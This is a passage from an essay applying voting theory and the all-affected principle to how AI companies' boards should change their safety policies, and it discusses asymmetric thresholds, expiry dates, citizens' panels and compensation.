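The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much worse it is to overdo the activity than to underdo it. With λ = 3/4, one unit too much does three times as much harm as one unit too little. Weitzman compares this to a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

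Without a rule, the party that wants the most can keep adding particles at hardly any cost until the level reaches its ideal, and Weitzman assumes that the others cannot take them out again. The level therefore rises to the highest x in the world, and everybody else gets more than they want. Weitzman calls the party with the highest x the "free driver", by analogy with the free rider, who enjoys what other people pay for.

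Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the prediction in a laboratory. Six teams contributed to a common total. Two teams did best if the total was 2, two if it was 6 and two, the free drivers, if it was 10. A total of 6 would have been best for the group, but the average was 9.8, and the teams together earned 82% of the maximum. When teams could also cancel one another's contributions, the average fell to almost exactly 6, but the total swung so widely from round to round that earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum.

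An AI developer with lax safety rules is in a similar position, because nobody can escape an engineered pandemic by buying from a more careful company. The likeness is only partial, since few companies can afford to build an advanced model, and outsiders can reduce some of the danger themselves, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

### The best level and the vote that reaches it

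Let F(y) be the share of people who want no more than y. If the level rises slightly above y, these people lose λ each per unit, and the remaining share, 1 − F(y), gain 1 − λ each. The average loss per person therefore changes, per unit, by

λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ).

This is negative while F(y) is below 1 − λ, so raising the level still helps. The best level is where F(y) reaches 1 − λ.

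Weitzman proved that voting leads to the best level if raising the level takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes a share 1 − λ. Below the best level, more than a share λ of voters want an increase, and above it, at least 1 − λ want a decrease, so either change would pass. At the best level, neither side has enough votes to change it, apart from exact ties. With λ = 1/2, this is the old result that majority voting gives the median voter's choice.

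Suppose 100 people care about the level of risk that a safety framework permits. Ten want 0, 25 want 2, 45 want 4, and 20 insiders want 10.

| Permitted risk | People who want no more than this | Total loss, λ = 3/4 | Insiders' part of that loss | Total loss, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 107.5 | 50 | 215 |
| 2 | 35 | 77.5 | 40 | 135 |
| 4 | 80 | 97.5 | 30 | 105 |
| 10 | 100 | 427.5 | 0 | 285 |

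With λ = 3/4, the best level is 2, the lowest level at which at least a quarter of people want no more. If everybody votes, 65 people favor moving from 2 to 4, but an increase needs 75 votes. Starting from 4, the 35 people who prefer 2 can lower the level, since a decrease needs only 25. With λ = 1/2, the best level is 4, and simple majority rule reaches it.

If only the 20 insiders vote, the result is 10 whatever the threshold, because all of them want 10. The total loss is then five and a half times the loss at 2, and the insiders bear none of it.

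Real insiders may disagree with one another. If six of the 20 wanted 4, the three-quarters rule would bring the level down to 4 even if only insiders voted, while a simple majority would leave it at 10. On a board of seven, the same rule requires six votes to loosen and two to tighten, so the second most cautious director always gets their preferred level. An asymmetric rule among insiders therefore lets a cautious insider set the level, and it protects outsiders to the extent that this insider wants the same level they do.

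### How much depends on the assumptions

Weitzman set λ at 3/4 for geoengineering "somewhat arbitrarily", and suggested that a more cautious person might choose 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. In the example, all three values give a level of 2, as does any λ between 0.65 and 0.90. But if one unit too much risk were a hundred times as bad as one unit too little, λ would be about 0.99, the best level would be 0, and any one of the 100 people could veto an increase. Buchanan and Tullock reached a similar conclusion about decisions that can take away people's lives or property.

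The model also assumes that everybody has the same λ, and Weitzman admits he has no strong basis for this. A vote reflects how many people object but not how badly each would suffer. Suppose the ten people who want no risk would lose ten times as much per unit as the others, perhaps because they live where an attack is most likely. The best level would then be 0, where the total loss is 107.5, compared with 212.5 at 2. The vote would still set the level at 2, because ten people are too few to lower it.

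Losses in the model also grow linearly, so for somebody who wants 0, going from 8 to 10 is no worse than going from 0 to 2. The danger from AI models could rise much more steeply.

The assumption that there is only one level to choose causes the most trouble for a safety framework. Some revisions, such as Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, loosen and tighten at once. If loosening needs more votes than tightening, somebody has to decide whether such a change is a loosening, and the people proposing it would gain by calling it a clarification. They could also attach a small tightening to a large loosening. A board could guard against this by voting on each provision separately and applying the higher vote threshold to any provision that permits something the old text did not. It would still need someone to judge doubtful cases.

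### A gap between the two thresholds

Many people would find it odd to let two of seven directors tighten a rule against the wishes of the other five. A more conventional arrangement would require six votes to loosen and four to tighten. This can have the opposite effect to Weitzman's rule, even though it looks like a moderate version of it.

In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) study voters who repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change what they want. The last choice stays in force until enough voters agree to replace it. In one example with three voters, simple majority keeps a certain policy in force 69% of the time. Dziuda and Loeper then require all three votes to restore that policy, while two can still replace it. The policy would be in force 55% of the time if the voters thought only about the present, but it is in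 force 99.96% of the time when they look ahead.

When loosening a rule takes more votes than tightening it, voters who like the looser rule know that they may never get it back, so they refuse to give it up even when they would prefer a stricter one for a while. Dziuda and Loeper suspect that a rule on the US budget, which in effect requires 60% of senators to increase the deficit but only a majority to reduce it, may discourage politicians from reducing it. Similarly, a director of an AI company might favour stricter safeguards for six months after an alarming test but vote against them, knowing that two cautious colleagues could keep them in place for years.

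The 99.96% figure comes from an example chosen to show that the effect is possible, and the effect would be weaker if the voters cared less about the future or disagreed less. The effect arises because different people cast the deciding votes for tightening and loosening. Weitzman's two thresholds add up to one, so the same director decides both. That director can tighten the rule today and loosen it when the danger has passed, and so has no reason to hold back from tightening. As long as the directors stay in the same order of caution, requiring six votes to loosen and two to tighten should avoid the problem that six and four create, but it would let two directors hold up the whole company.

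### Decisions that nobody can undo

Weitzman assumes that voters know what they want, but directors are often unsure because they are still finding out what a model can do and how people will misuse it. An unsure person deciding alone can gain by waiting, since new information may reveal a mistake before it becomes permanent. A group can also learn by waiting, but its members have to guess how the others will act on what they learn.

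*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies a group that can approve a permanent project now or vote on it again one period later. In the simplest case, the project costs every member an amount c in each period, and each member has an even chance of getting a benefit of 1. Members know whether they benefit in the current period but not whether they will benefit in the next.

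In a large group with a good project and c = 0.2, somebody who gets no benefit today loses 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 next period, so approving the project is worth 0.1. Under simple majority, the project would have about an even chance of passing next time, so waiting is worth 0.15 and this person votes no. If approval takes two thirds of the votes, the project will almost certainly fail next time, because only about half the group will benefit then. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, so this person votes yes today. Everybody therefore approves the project immediately under the stricter rule.

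The same reasoning makes people more careful about a bad project, with c = 0.8. Someone who benefits today gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 later. Under simple majority, this person votes yes because the project might pass next time anyway, leaving them with no gain to offset the loss. Under the two-thirds rule, that risk disappears, so the person votes no.

| Project | Voter | Approve now | Wait, simple majority | Wait, two-thirds rule |
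|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, c = 0.2 | Gets no benefit today | +0.10 | +0.15 | about 0 |
| Bad, c = 0.8 | Benefits today | −0.10 | −0.15 | about 0 |

When c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best rule requires between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds of the votes. Simple majority would be best if there were no second vote, but with a second vote it is the worst of all the rules from simple majority to unanimity.

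Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, object that two periods of equal importance are a poor model of decisions whose consequences last for decades. In their model, the group keeps voting, with no time limit, until it chooses the permanent option. Under simple majority, the group may choose that option quickly even when it would be best never to choose it, because members see little point in holding out if they expect the others to give in soon. A high enough threshold prevents this. They also find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

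These results support requiring a supermajority for irreversible steps, which include only some loosenings. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. If it instead lets customers use the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model later, though it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. A strict rule can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

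Messner and Polborn's work gives less support to asymmetric thresholds as such. When they let the group repeal a project, they assume that repeal takes the same majority as approval, and the best majority is then between 7/11 and 3/4.

Like Buchanan and Tullock's argument, their case for a supermajority depends on role uncertainty. The more closely a person's future interests match their present ones, the lower the best threshold, and if they match perfectly, a simple majority is best again. Directors who expect to profit from looser rules both this year and next are close to that case. Outsiders may benefit greatly from waiting, because they could learn that a model is dangerous before it reaches them, but that benefit would give the directors no selfish reason to adopt a supermajority.

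### When the evidence changes quickly

Waiting is more useful when people will soon learn something from it. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) reaches a related result for votes that arrive over time, where the best threshold falls as the remaining votes become less informative. If a decisive test of a model will be ready in a month, a board has good reason to require near-unanimous agreement before acting today. But waiting doesn't produce every kind of evidence. If a developer can learn how a safeguard works in a hospital only by letting a few hospitals try the model, a small trial is more useful than another month's delay.

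Quick changes in evidence also make restrictions obsolete, and a framework that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen will accumulate obsolete restrictions. Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes this pattern in American financial law. Congress adds rules in a crisis, before anyone understands its causes, and then leaves them alone as knowledge improves. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small revisions to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and eight to exempt the smallest firms from one auditing requirement of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Romano is a strong critic of these laws, and other scholars would call some of the same rules useful. AI companies can act much faster than Congress, as Anthropic's six revisions in about fourteen months show, but a six-vote requirement would slow them.

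Directors on the more perceptive board of seven from the earlier example approve good changes, such as removing an obsolete restriction, with probability 0.8. Suppose one restriction a year becomes obsolete and the board votes every year on whether to remove each obsolete one. If the directors decide independently each year and removal takes six votes, fewer than one obsolete restriction remains on average after the vote. Under unanimity, nearly four remain. If the directors never change their minds, 42% of obsolete restrictions are never removed even under the six-vote rule, and about four accumulate in ten years.

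### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Romano proposes giving such rules an expiry date, along with powers to grant exemptions and run small experiments. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, also recommends expiry dates for laws about newly recognised risks, because they give legislators a set time to use what they have learned since the law passed. Kysar (2011), however, argues that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

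An expiry date on a safety rule can also let directors bypass the six-vote requirement for loosening it. If a safeguard lapses unless four of seven directors renew it, four directors can remove it by voting against renewal. To preserve the six-vote requirement, the company would have to let any two directors renew the safeguard. Inaction can end even a rule that many people want to keep. A US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent.

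A company could put the expiry date on the loosening instead. The old safeguard would return after a year unless six directors voted to keep it suspended. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in an earlier draft of *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, favour automatic expiry because it stops today's decision from becoming the starting point for the next one. Cautious directors can agree to a temporary loosening without fearing that it will become permanent. If temporary tightenings also expire, less cautious directors can accept one after an alarming test. But the directors must choose the right default to return to, and that may change as new models are developed.

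Under a scheduled review, unlike an expiry date, the current rule stays in force unless enough directors vote to change it. The table compares the two for the board of seven, showing how likely a good and a bad loosening are to be in force after ten yearly votes. As before, directors think afresh each year, and a good loosening is worth +1 and a bad one −3.

| Arrangement | Good loosening in force | Bad loosening in force | Value of the pair in year ten |
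|---|---|---|---|
| Six votes to loosen, no votes on tightening again | almost 100% | 48% | −0.43 |
| Loosening expires yearly, six votes to renew | 58% | 6% | 0.39 |
| Yearly review, six votes to loosen, four to tighten | 95% | 11% | 0.61 |

If a loosening can't be reversed, a bad one has to pass only one of ten votes to stay in force. Expiry prevents this but also ends many good loosenings after one unlucky vote. The review does best here because reversing a good loosening takes a majority. Its advantage would shrink or vanish if directors refused to tighten for fear of being unable to loosen again, or if they voted the same way every year. If directors could not tell good changes from bad ones, none of the three arrangements would have a positive value.

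Messner and Polborn's results also support fixed dates. They find that a group is often better off when it must decide once than when it can postpone the decision, even under the best majority rule. A lower threshold for the first vote and a higher one for later votes would remove this disadvantage, but they doubt that many groups could apply such a rule, because people can present an old proposal as a new one. A board could agree not to reconsider a rejected loosening before the next review unless somebody produces new evidence.

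Unlike thresholds, reviews can give outsiders a chance to object. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Gersen recounts Alexander Hamilton's argument that the limit would force Congress to debate the army in public and give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. If an AI company announced its review dates and published the proposed changes a month ahead, outsiders could at least object before the vote. Yearly reviews would be too slow for some decisions, such as whether OpenAI should release Astra. Anthropic's board could review the related safeguards more often, with each new Risk Report.

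A board that adopted any of these rules by simple majority could also repeal it by simple majority, unless the six-vote requirement covered its own repeal. Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why a country would accept limits on its freedom to act. Ideally, he writes, countries would settle λ at a constitutional convention, well before geoengineering became a real threat and while they were still uncertain how it would affect them. AI developers are past that point, and the 20 insiders in the example, who already get the 10 they want, would lose by agreeing to a vote of all 100.

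## Should everyone who bears the risk have a vote?

In the example of 100 people and 20 insiders, a vote by everyone would have set the permitted risk at 2, while a vote by the insiders set it at 10. The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, revived it in 1970 and immediately saw how far it might extend the vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because those elections affected them so profoundly.

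Dahl had governments in mind, but many writers now apply the principle to companies and charities too. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana, which cost about $100 million. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics think the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. If they are right, the patients who were harmed by this had little influence over the foundation's plans.

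### Why the list of voters keeps growing

Suppose a developer is able to loosen a safety rule. Loosening it would endanger people in one city, and keeping it would delay a treatment for patients in another. If only people the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can list the voters until the result is known. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded that the list must include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect.

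The list of voters also can't depend on the options before them, since somebody had to choose those options. Money or time spent on one project could have gone to another that would have affected different people. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore gives a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes the 2007 paper's conclusion, which is to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

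The case for a worldwide electorate relies much less on remote possibilities for an AI safety framework than for most decisions, because developers themselves warn of catastrophes that could reach anybody. But it still depends on whether being exposed to a risk counts as being affected. Lagerspetz's wording covers only people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. On a strict reading, someone who faces an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death would have no vote because they will probably be fine, even though about 800,000 deaths would be expected if everyone in the world faced the same risk. It seems more sensible to count exposure to the risk as being affected.

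Lagerspetz also thinks that only harms, not missed benefits, give people a right to take part. On that view, the people in the endangered city would vote but the patients waiting for the treatment might not, so the choice of voters would favor strict rules.

Goodin isn't worried about including too many people. He argues that if everyone votes purely on their interests, people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudices, mistakes and a wish to run other people's lives, so if a decision affects 1,000 people and a million unaffected people can vote too, the million could easily outvote the thousand.

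The arithmetic supports Lagerspetz. Even if the million voted at random, the gap between their yes and no votes would typically be about 1,000, so the affected group would lose about one time in six even if it voted unanimously. If 50.1% of the million voted against the group, it would lose by 1,000 votes. This is a problem when a danger threatens a single city, but not when it threatens everybody.

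People not yet born would also lose from a catastrophe, and they cannot vote. Goodin proposes appointing guardians for them, as courts do for children, provided the guardians know what the unborn need and are willing to act on it. Lagerspetz denies that this is participation, because the unborn cannot authorise anyone to speak for them.

### Should only those who must obey a rule vote on it?

Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a vote on the rules that bind them. Lagerspetz connects this view with historic campaigns for the vote, such as Olympe de Gouges's argument during the French Revolution that women, who could be sent to the scaffold, should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle seems to fit existing practice better than the all-affected principle, since most countries let their own citizens vote on their laws but let few foreigners do so.

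The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone a rule binds. A safety framework binds the company that adopts it and the people who work there, so the principle would support a vote for Anthropic's engineers, most of whom have none today. It would not support a vote for someone a stolen model might kill, because that person has no duties under the policy.

Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, try to find the most credible version of the principle and conclude that it still has serious difficulties. The example closest to an AI developer's policy is in an earlier version of their paper, published in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman (2022). In that example, a pollution law binds only polluters, which raises the question of whether only they should vote on it or whether the people who drink the water should vote too.

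One way to give outsiders a vote is to read the law as binding everybody on a condition. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine a law about how Bavarians may make sausages. If it binds all Bavarians in case they ever make sausages, people who only eat them also get a vote. But they get it because they might become sausage makers, when the obvious reason is that a bad sausage could poison them. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's policy binds everyone on earth in case they take a job at Anthropic, which would be a rather poor reason to give outsiders a vote when they already bear the risk.

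Another option is to give anyone who is subject to enough of the rules a vote on all of them, but someone must then decide how many are enough. Counting the rules is not a good test, because one long law can contain the same duties as ten short ones, and a few rules may matter more to a person than all the rest. Goodin and Arrhenius find that they cannot set a sensible threshold without asking how much the rules affect people, which brings back the principle they were trying to avoid.

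Goodin and Arrhenius also point out that governments can do people great harm without ordering them to do anything, such as by starting a war. People presumably need a say in that for the same reason they need a say in laws. A board that loosens a safety rule likewise issues no orders to the public. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a special case of the all-affected one, which seems right for AI developers. Being bound by a rule is one way a decision can affect someone, and other ways can be much worse.

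A defender of the companies could reject both principles by appealing to a traditional view that Goodin calls communitarian. On this view, an existing group may govern itself, and who belongs to it is not a question for democratic theory. Goodin objects that this would make a country where one person in a thousand can vote as democratic as one where every adult can.

The political theorist Anna Stilz, as summarised by Fung and Gray, makes a better case for limits. She argues that a group with shared values can lose control of its own life if outsiders get votes, and that churches, universities and companies can govern themselves legitimately without being democracies. She accepts that affected people are sometimes entitled to a voice, but doubts that votes protect their most important interests well, because a minority can always lose. Self-government is a strong reason to let a company choose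 its products and managers, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what risks strangers must run. Stilz's doubt about minorities is harder to answer, and it applies even if the whole world votes.

### When most voters live far from the harm

Hamilton and Eynan (2022), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, study towns that vote on whether to accept a landfill or a waste plant. Everyone who would suffer has a vote. The firm offers the town a payment that benefits all residents equally, but the nuisance is worst next to the site. A resident votes yes if the payment benefits them at least as much as the nuisance harms them.

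To win a simple majority as cheaply as possible, the firm pays each resident just enough to satisfy the one at the median distance from the site. In one of Hamilton and Eynan's cases, the number of residents at each distance rises steadily with distance, and the nuisance falls steadily to zero at the far edge. Suppose the town has 9,000 people and the nuisance costs $1,000 to a resident right beside the site. The median resident loses $293, so the firm offers everyone that amount, for a total of $2.64 million. The town votes yes, but its residents lose an average of $333 each, or $3 million in total, so the town ends up $364,000 poorer.

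The size of the majority needed to fix this depends on where people live. The resident who bears the average cost lives two thirds of the way from the site to the far edge of town, and five ninths of the population live farther out. If approval takes five ninths of the votes, the firm has to offer each resident $333, which covers the town's total loss. The people beside the site still lose $667 each, because the firm pays everyone the same amount.

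Hamilton and Eynan tested the model on the populations of 118 counties in New York and Pennsylvania, with an imaginary facility in each. In 116 of them, a simple majority would have accepted too small a payment. When the nuisance fell steadily with distance, majorities from 50.15% to 58.93% were enough to correct this, and half the counties needed less than 52.5%. When the harm was concentrated close to the site, the required majority rose steeply, from 52.5% to 88.5% with one arrangement of the population. In some counties, the total harm was then more than twice the payment that a simple majority would have accepted.

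Some AI risks are spread evenly, and others fall mostly on a few people, as with the landfill. If loosening a safety rule gave most people a slightly better product but exposed a few hospitals to more attacks, a vote of everyone could approve it by a wide margin. An important difference from the landfill is that a developer that loosens a safety rule normally pays the public nothing.

### Votes in proportion to the stake

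Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that people should have more votes on a decision the more it affects them. They reason from personal autonomy that people should control their own lives, and should at least share control over what they can only decide together. Equal votes let people who barely care about a decision overrule somebody whose life depends on it.

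Their example has three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. Suppose each proposal would benefit its supporter by 5 and harm each opponent by 1. If votes are proportional to stakes, the supporter has five of the seven votes and every proposal passes. Each person then gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3, compared with zero under equal votes.

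Weighted votes would also solve the landfill problem. Let p be each resident's benefit from the payment and cᵢ resident i's cost. If the weight of each vote is the size of that resident's gain or loss, the yes side wins when

Σ(p − cᵢ) > 0,

which is when the average benefit exceeds the average cost. No special majority is needed. Weighting also corrects a fault in Weitzman's two-threshold rule. When ten people out of 100 stood to lose ten times as much per unit of risk as the others, that rule set the level at 2, although 0 was best. With ten votes each, those ten people would have 100 votes out of 190, more than enough to bring the level down to 0.

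Angell and Huseby reject distributing votes to maximise total welfare or even total autonomy, since that could justify taking votes from some people to benefit others. They also reject two other ways of dividing votes. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total amount of voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Someone endangered by five AI developers would then have to split their vote five ways, and would have less say over each developer than someone endangered by only one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give extra weight to the votes of people who have less than justice requires. Angell and Huseby reply that voters disagree about what justice requires, and that a poor person barely affected by a decision should not outvote a richer person whose plans depend on it.

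Weighting votes by stakes could favor rich people, who may have more money at stake. If money measured stakes, a shareholder who expected to gain $10 million from a loosened safety rule would have as many votes as 10,000 people who each bore an expected loss of $1,000. Angell and Huseby deny that large sums always mean strong interests, and they think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They would also disregard an interest in harming others, but the shareholder's interest would still count because it is an interest in profit. Their point about large sums is a stronger reply, because losing one's life is worse than failing to become richer. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

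Angell and Huseby set practical problems aside, but they are severe for AI. Somebody has to measure the stakes before the vote. If a loosened rule adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, each outsider's expected loss is about $1,000 by the earlier calculation. If it adds a 1 in 10 million chance, the loss is about $1. Directors and their critics may disagree by that much about the same model, so whoever sets the voting weights largely determines the result.

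### What would it cost to ask everybody?

Even Goodin accepts that a worldwide vote on everything is infeasible. He wants people to look for the closest feasible arrangement, and suggests compensation as one substitute for a vote. Lagerspetz thinks this concession undermines Goodin's position, because people turned to the all-affected principle to learn where to draw the boundaries of an electorate, and Goodin's version sets none. If the whole world cannot vote, it does not follow that the next largest group should, because whatever made a worldwide vote impractical may count against that group too.

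In the consent calculus, if everyone who could be harmed becomes a voter, the outsiders' loss X becomes part of C. A unanimous vote would then protect everybody, as Buchanan and Tullock assumed. But D would also rise, probably at an increasing rate as the group grows. *The Costs of Decision-Making* compares a country of 100 voters, where a simple majority takes 51, with one of 1,000, where it takes 501. A simple majority of a world electorate would take billions.

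Unanimity becomes practically impossible long before that. Suppose people decide independently and one in 1,000 would refuse any given change, however good it was.

| Number of people who must all agree | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A person who refuses may be confused, or may have noticed a danger that everybody else missed. Others may refuse only because they want to be paid, so one person's demand could block a loosening that would save thousands of lives.

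Fung and Gray argue that the principle requires influence, which people can have without a vote. For example, they can speak at a hearing or join a union that bargains for them, and a law can require decision-makers to study the effects on them. Some institutions already give more influence to the people most affected. A school's parent–teacher association, for instance, is open to parents and teachers but normally not to their neighbours. Dahl counted 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York region and thought the same impulse helped explain them.

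A still more modest use of the principle is as a warning sign. When a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, something may be wrong, even if the remedy is a legal right rather than a vote. Despite the criticism, Lagerspetz allows that a much weaker version of the principle may be defensible. Accepting influence as a substitute for a vote is risky because influence is easy to offer and hard to measure. A company can consult outsiders by reading a thousand public comments and still change nothing.

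### A panel drawn by lot

A randomly chosen panel could cast a real vote at far lower cost. If 60% of the public would oppose a loosening, a panel of 25 people would have a majority against it 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The company has to inform only the panel members, and with majority voting no single member can hold out for a payment.

A panel also has two advantages over a board. Nobody knows in advance who will be on it, and its members become ordinary outsiders again when it ends, which restores some of the role uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock needed. The members of a panel that meets once to decide one question also have no later votes to trade, so they cannot exchange favours at someone else's expense.

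*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, some more accurate and others better able to explain their decisions, and voted on which they preferred in each of four situations. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and making decisions about offenders.

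The jurors evidently distinguished between uses, and they did not always prefer the system that was easiest to check. This counts against the fear that outsiders would block anything they did not understand. But the juries had only 36 members in total, their votes were not binding, and a badly explained kidney match would do far less harm than an engineered pandemic. A panel on a safety framework would have to judge evidence that experts dispute, some of it secret, and whoever prepared the briefing could steer the result. If the company prepared it, the panel might do little more than repeat the board's opinion.

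Small panels can also miss small groups. If loosening a rule mainly endangers 1% of the population, a random panel of 101 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The organisers could reserve seats for people at special risk, but they would first have to identify those people.

### Neighbours and shareholders

Two existing laws give a special say to people whom a change would hurt, without a general vote. The first is the zoning protest, which Buchanan and Tullock call the "20 per cent protest rule". A fifth of the nearby owners can block an exception to the zoning plan, so four fifths must at least tacitly consent. An owner who demands too much may not find enough allies to block the exception, and therefore has reason to accept a fair offer.

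In Texas, if the owners of 20% of the land within 200 feet objected to a rezoning, it needed approval from three quarters of the city council. In 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 24, which raised the threshold for objections to 60% for changes that would allow more housing. Even when objections reach that threshold, a majority of the whole council can now approve such a change. Supporters of the bill said that a handful of owners were blocking homes during a housing shortage, and some called the old rule a "tyrant's veto". Opponents feared that homeowners would lose their say over what was built next to them.

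The old Texas rule let people who would lose from new homes protest, but not the people who would have lived in them. A right to protest looser AI safety rules would have the same bias, because patients waiting for a treatment could not protest a delay. It could still be useful if it only raised the number of directors who must agree, and if those directors, like the more perceptive board of seven, could tell good changes from bad. A developer would also need a substitute for the 200-foot limit on who could protest, since the people at risk from an AI model do not live around it.

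The second law protects shareholders. Under section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law, a company cannot change its charter in a way that adversely alters the powers, preferences or special rights of one class of shares unless a majority of that class, voting separately, approves. This applies even to shares that normally carry no vote, so their holders can block such a change even if the voting shareholders support it.

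Courts read the protection narrowly. Fox and Snap changed their charters to shield their officers from some lawsuits, and holders of non-voting shares argued that losing the right to sue entitled them to a class vote. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because that right belonged to all shareholders rather than to one class in particular. A class vote protects the rights that a charter specifically gives the class, and no charter gives outsiders a right to safety.

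An AI developer could create something similar by listing the safeguards that exist to protect outsiders and promising not to weaken them unless a citizens' panel approves. Like the outside reviewer in the earlier example, the panel could veto changes the board had approved. That reviewer stopped four out of five bad changes and few good ones, but nobody has shown that a panel would do as well. The list itself would also need protection, or the board could remove a safeguard from it one month and weaken that safeguard the next.

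### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to ask outsiders what they want. In 2026, US polls found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast and many worried about its possible dangers.

An outsider who expects to oppose most loosenings should want them to be hard to pass, and these findings suggest that many Americans would. The inference is weak, though, because someone can think AI is moving too fast in general and still want a particular restriction lifted so that a hospital can use a model. Respondents were also asked about the pace of AI, not about any company's safety framework, and most have presumably never read one.

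A poll also sets no percentage at which a board must stop, so respondents have nothing to bargain with and little reason to study the question before they answer. Each answer counts the same, whether the respondent is mildly uneasy or runs a hospital that attackers once shut down. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a binding vote of all Americans would leave most outsiders without a vote.

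## Can compensation take the place of consent?

Goodin suggests compensation as a substitute for a worldwide vote. His electorate was so large because it had to include everyone a decision might affect, and compensation avoids this problem because damages go only to the people it did affect. But those people receive money for a decision they had no chance to refuse.

### The smoking chimney

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that requiring everyone's agreement is equivalent to requiring full compensation, as long as "compensation" means whatever payment secures agreement. Their example is a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. Suppose the smoke costs the residents $300,000 and a filter would cost the factory $200,000. Taxing the residents $250,000 and paying that money to the factory to install the filter would leave each side $50,000 better off, so everyone could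 agree to it. If the filter costs $400,000, no payment will satisfy both sides. Buchanan and Tullock then call the externality "only apparent and not real", although the smoke still harms the residents.

If the gains from a change exceed the losses, the people who gain can pay the losers enough to agree. If the losers refuse every offer the gainers can afford, the gains therefore did not exceed the losses. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that this argument leaves out decision costs.

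They add that the residents could buy the factory and run it themselves. Anthropic could go public at more than $1 trillion, or about $125 per person worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). By the earlier calculation, a loosening that added 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk of death would cost each person $1,000. Humanity would be better off buying the company and keeping the old rule, but nobody could collect the money, and the buyers would then have to deal with every rival.

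The residents pay in this example because the factory starts with the right to emit smoke. For small losses, who starts with the right mainly affects who ends up richer, but when lives are at stake it can determine whether the harmful activity goes ahead. Someone who owns $1 million can pay at most $1 million to avoid certain death, but might not accept death for any sum. If so, and a change that would kill this person earns a company $5 million, the company cannot buy the person's consent and the person cannot pay the company enough to give up the change.

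### Why only an agreed payment is consent

Economists often use a weaker test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a reform counts as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts Kaldor's example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question, on which an economist had no special authority.

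Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, uses the Kaldor-Hicks test to judge voting rules. By that test, a rule also fails when it lets one voter block a change that would benefit the others far more than it would harm the objector. The example of the seven directors applied the same test by adding up everyone's gains and losses. A total above zero meant that the winners could have compensated the losers, but nothing in the example required them to. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself, because a change and its reversal can both pass.

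Suppose a loosened safety rule earns a developer $10 million and exposes 100 small businesses to attacks that cost each of them $50,000.

| Arrangement | Developer | Each business | Can a business refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of $60,000 agreed beforehand | +$4 million | +$10,000 | Yes |
| Full damages after the attacks | +$5 million | 0 | No |
| Kaldor-Hicks test, no payment | +$10 million | −$50,000 | No |

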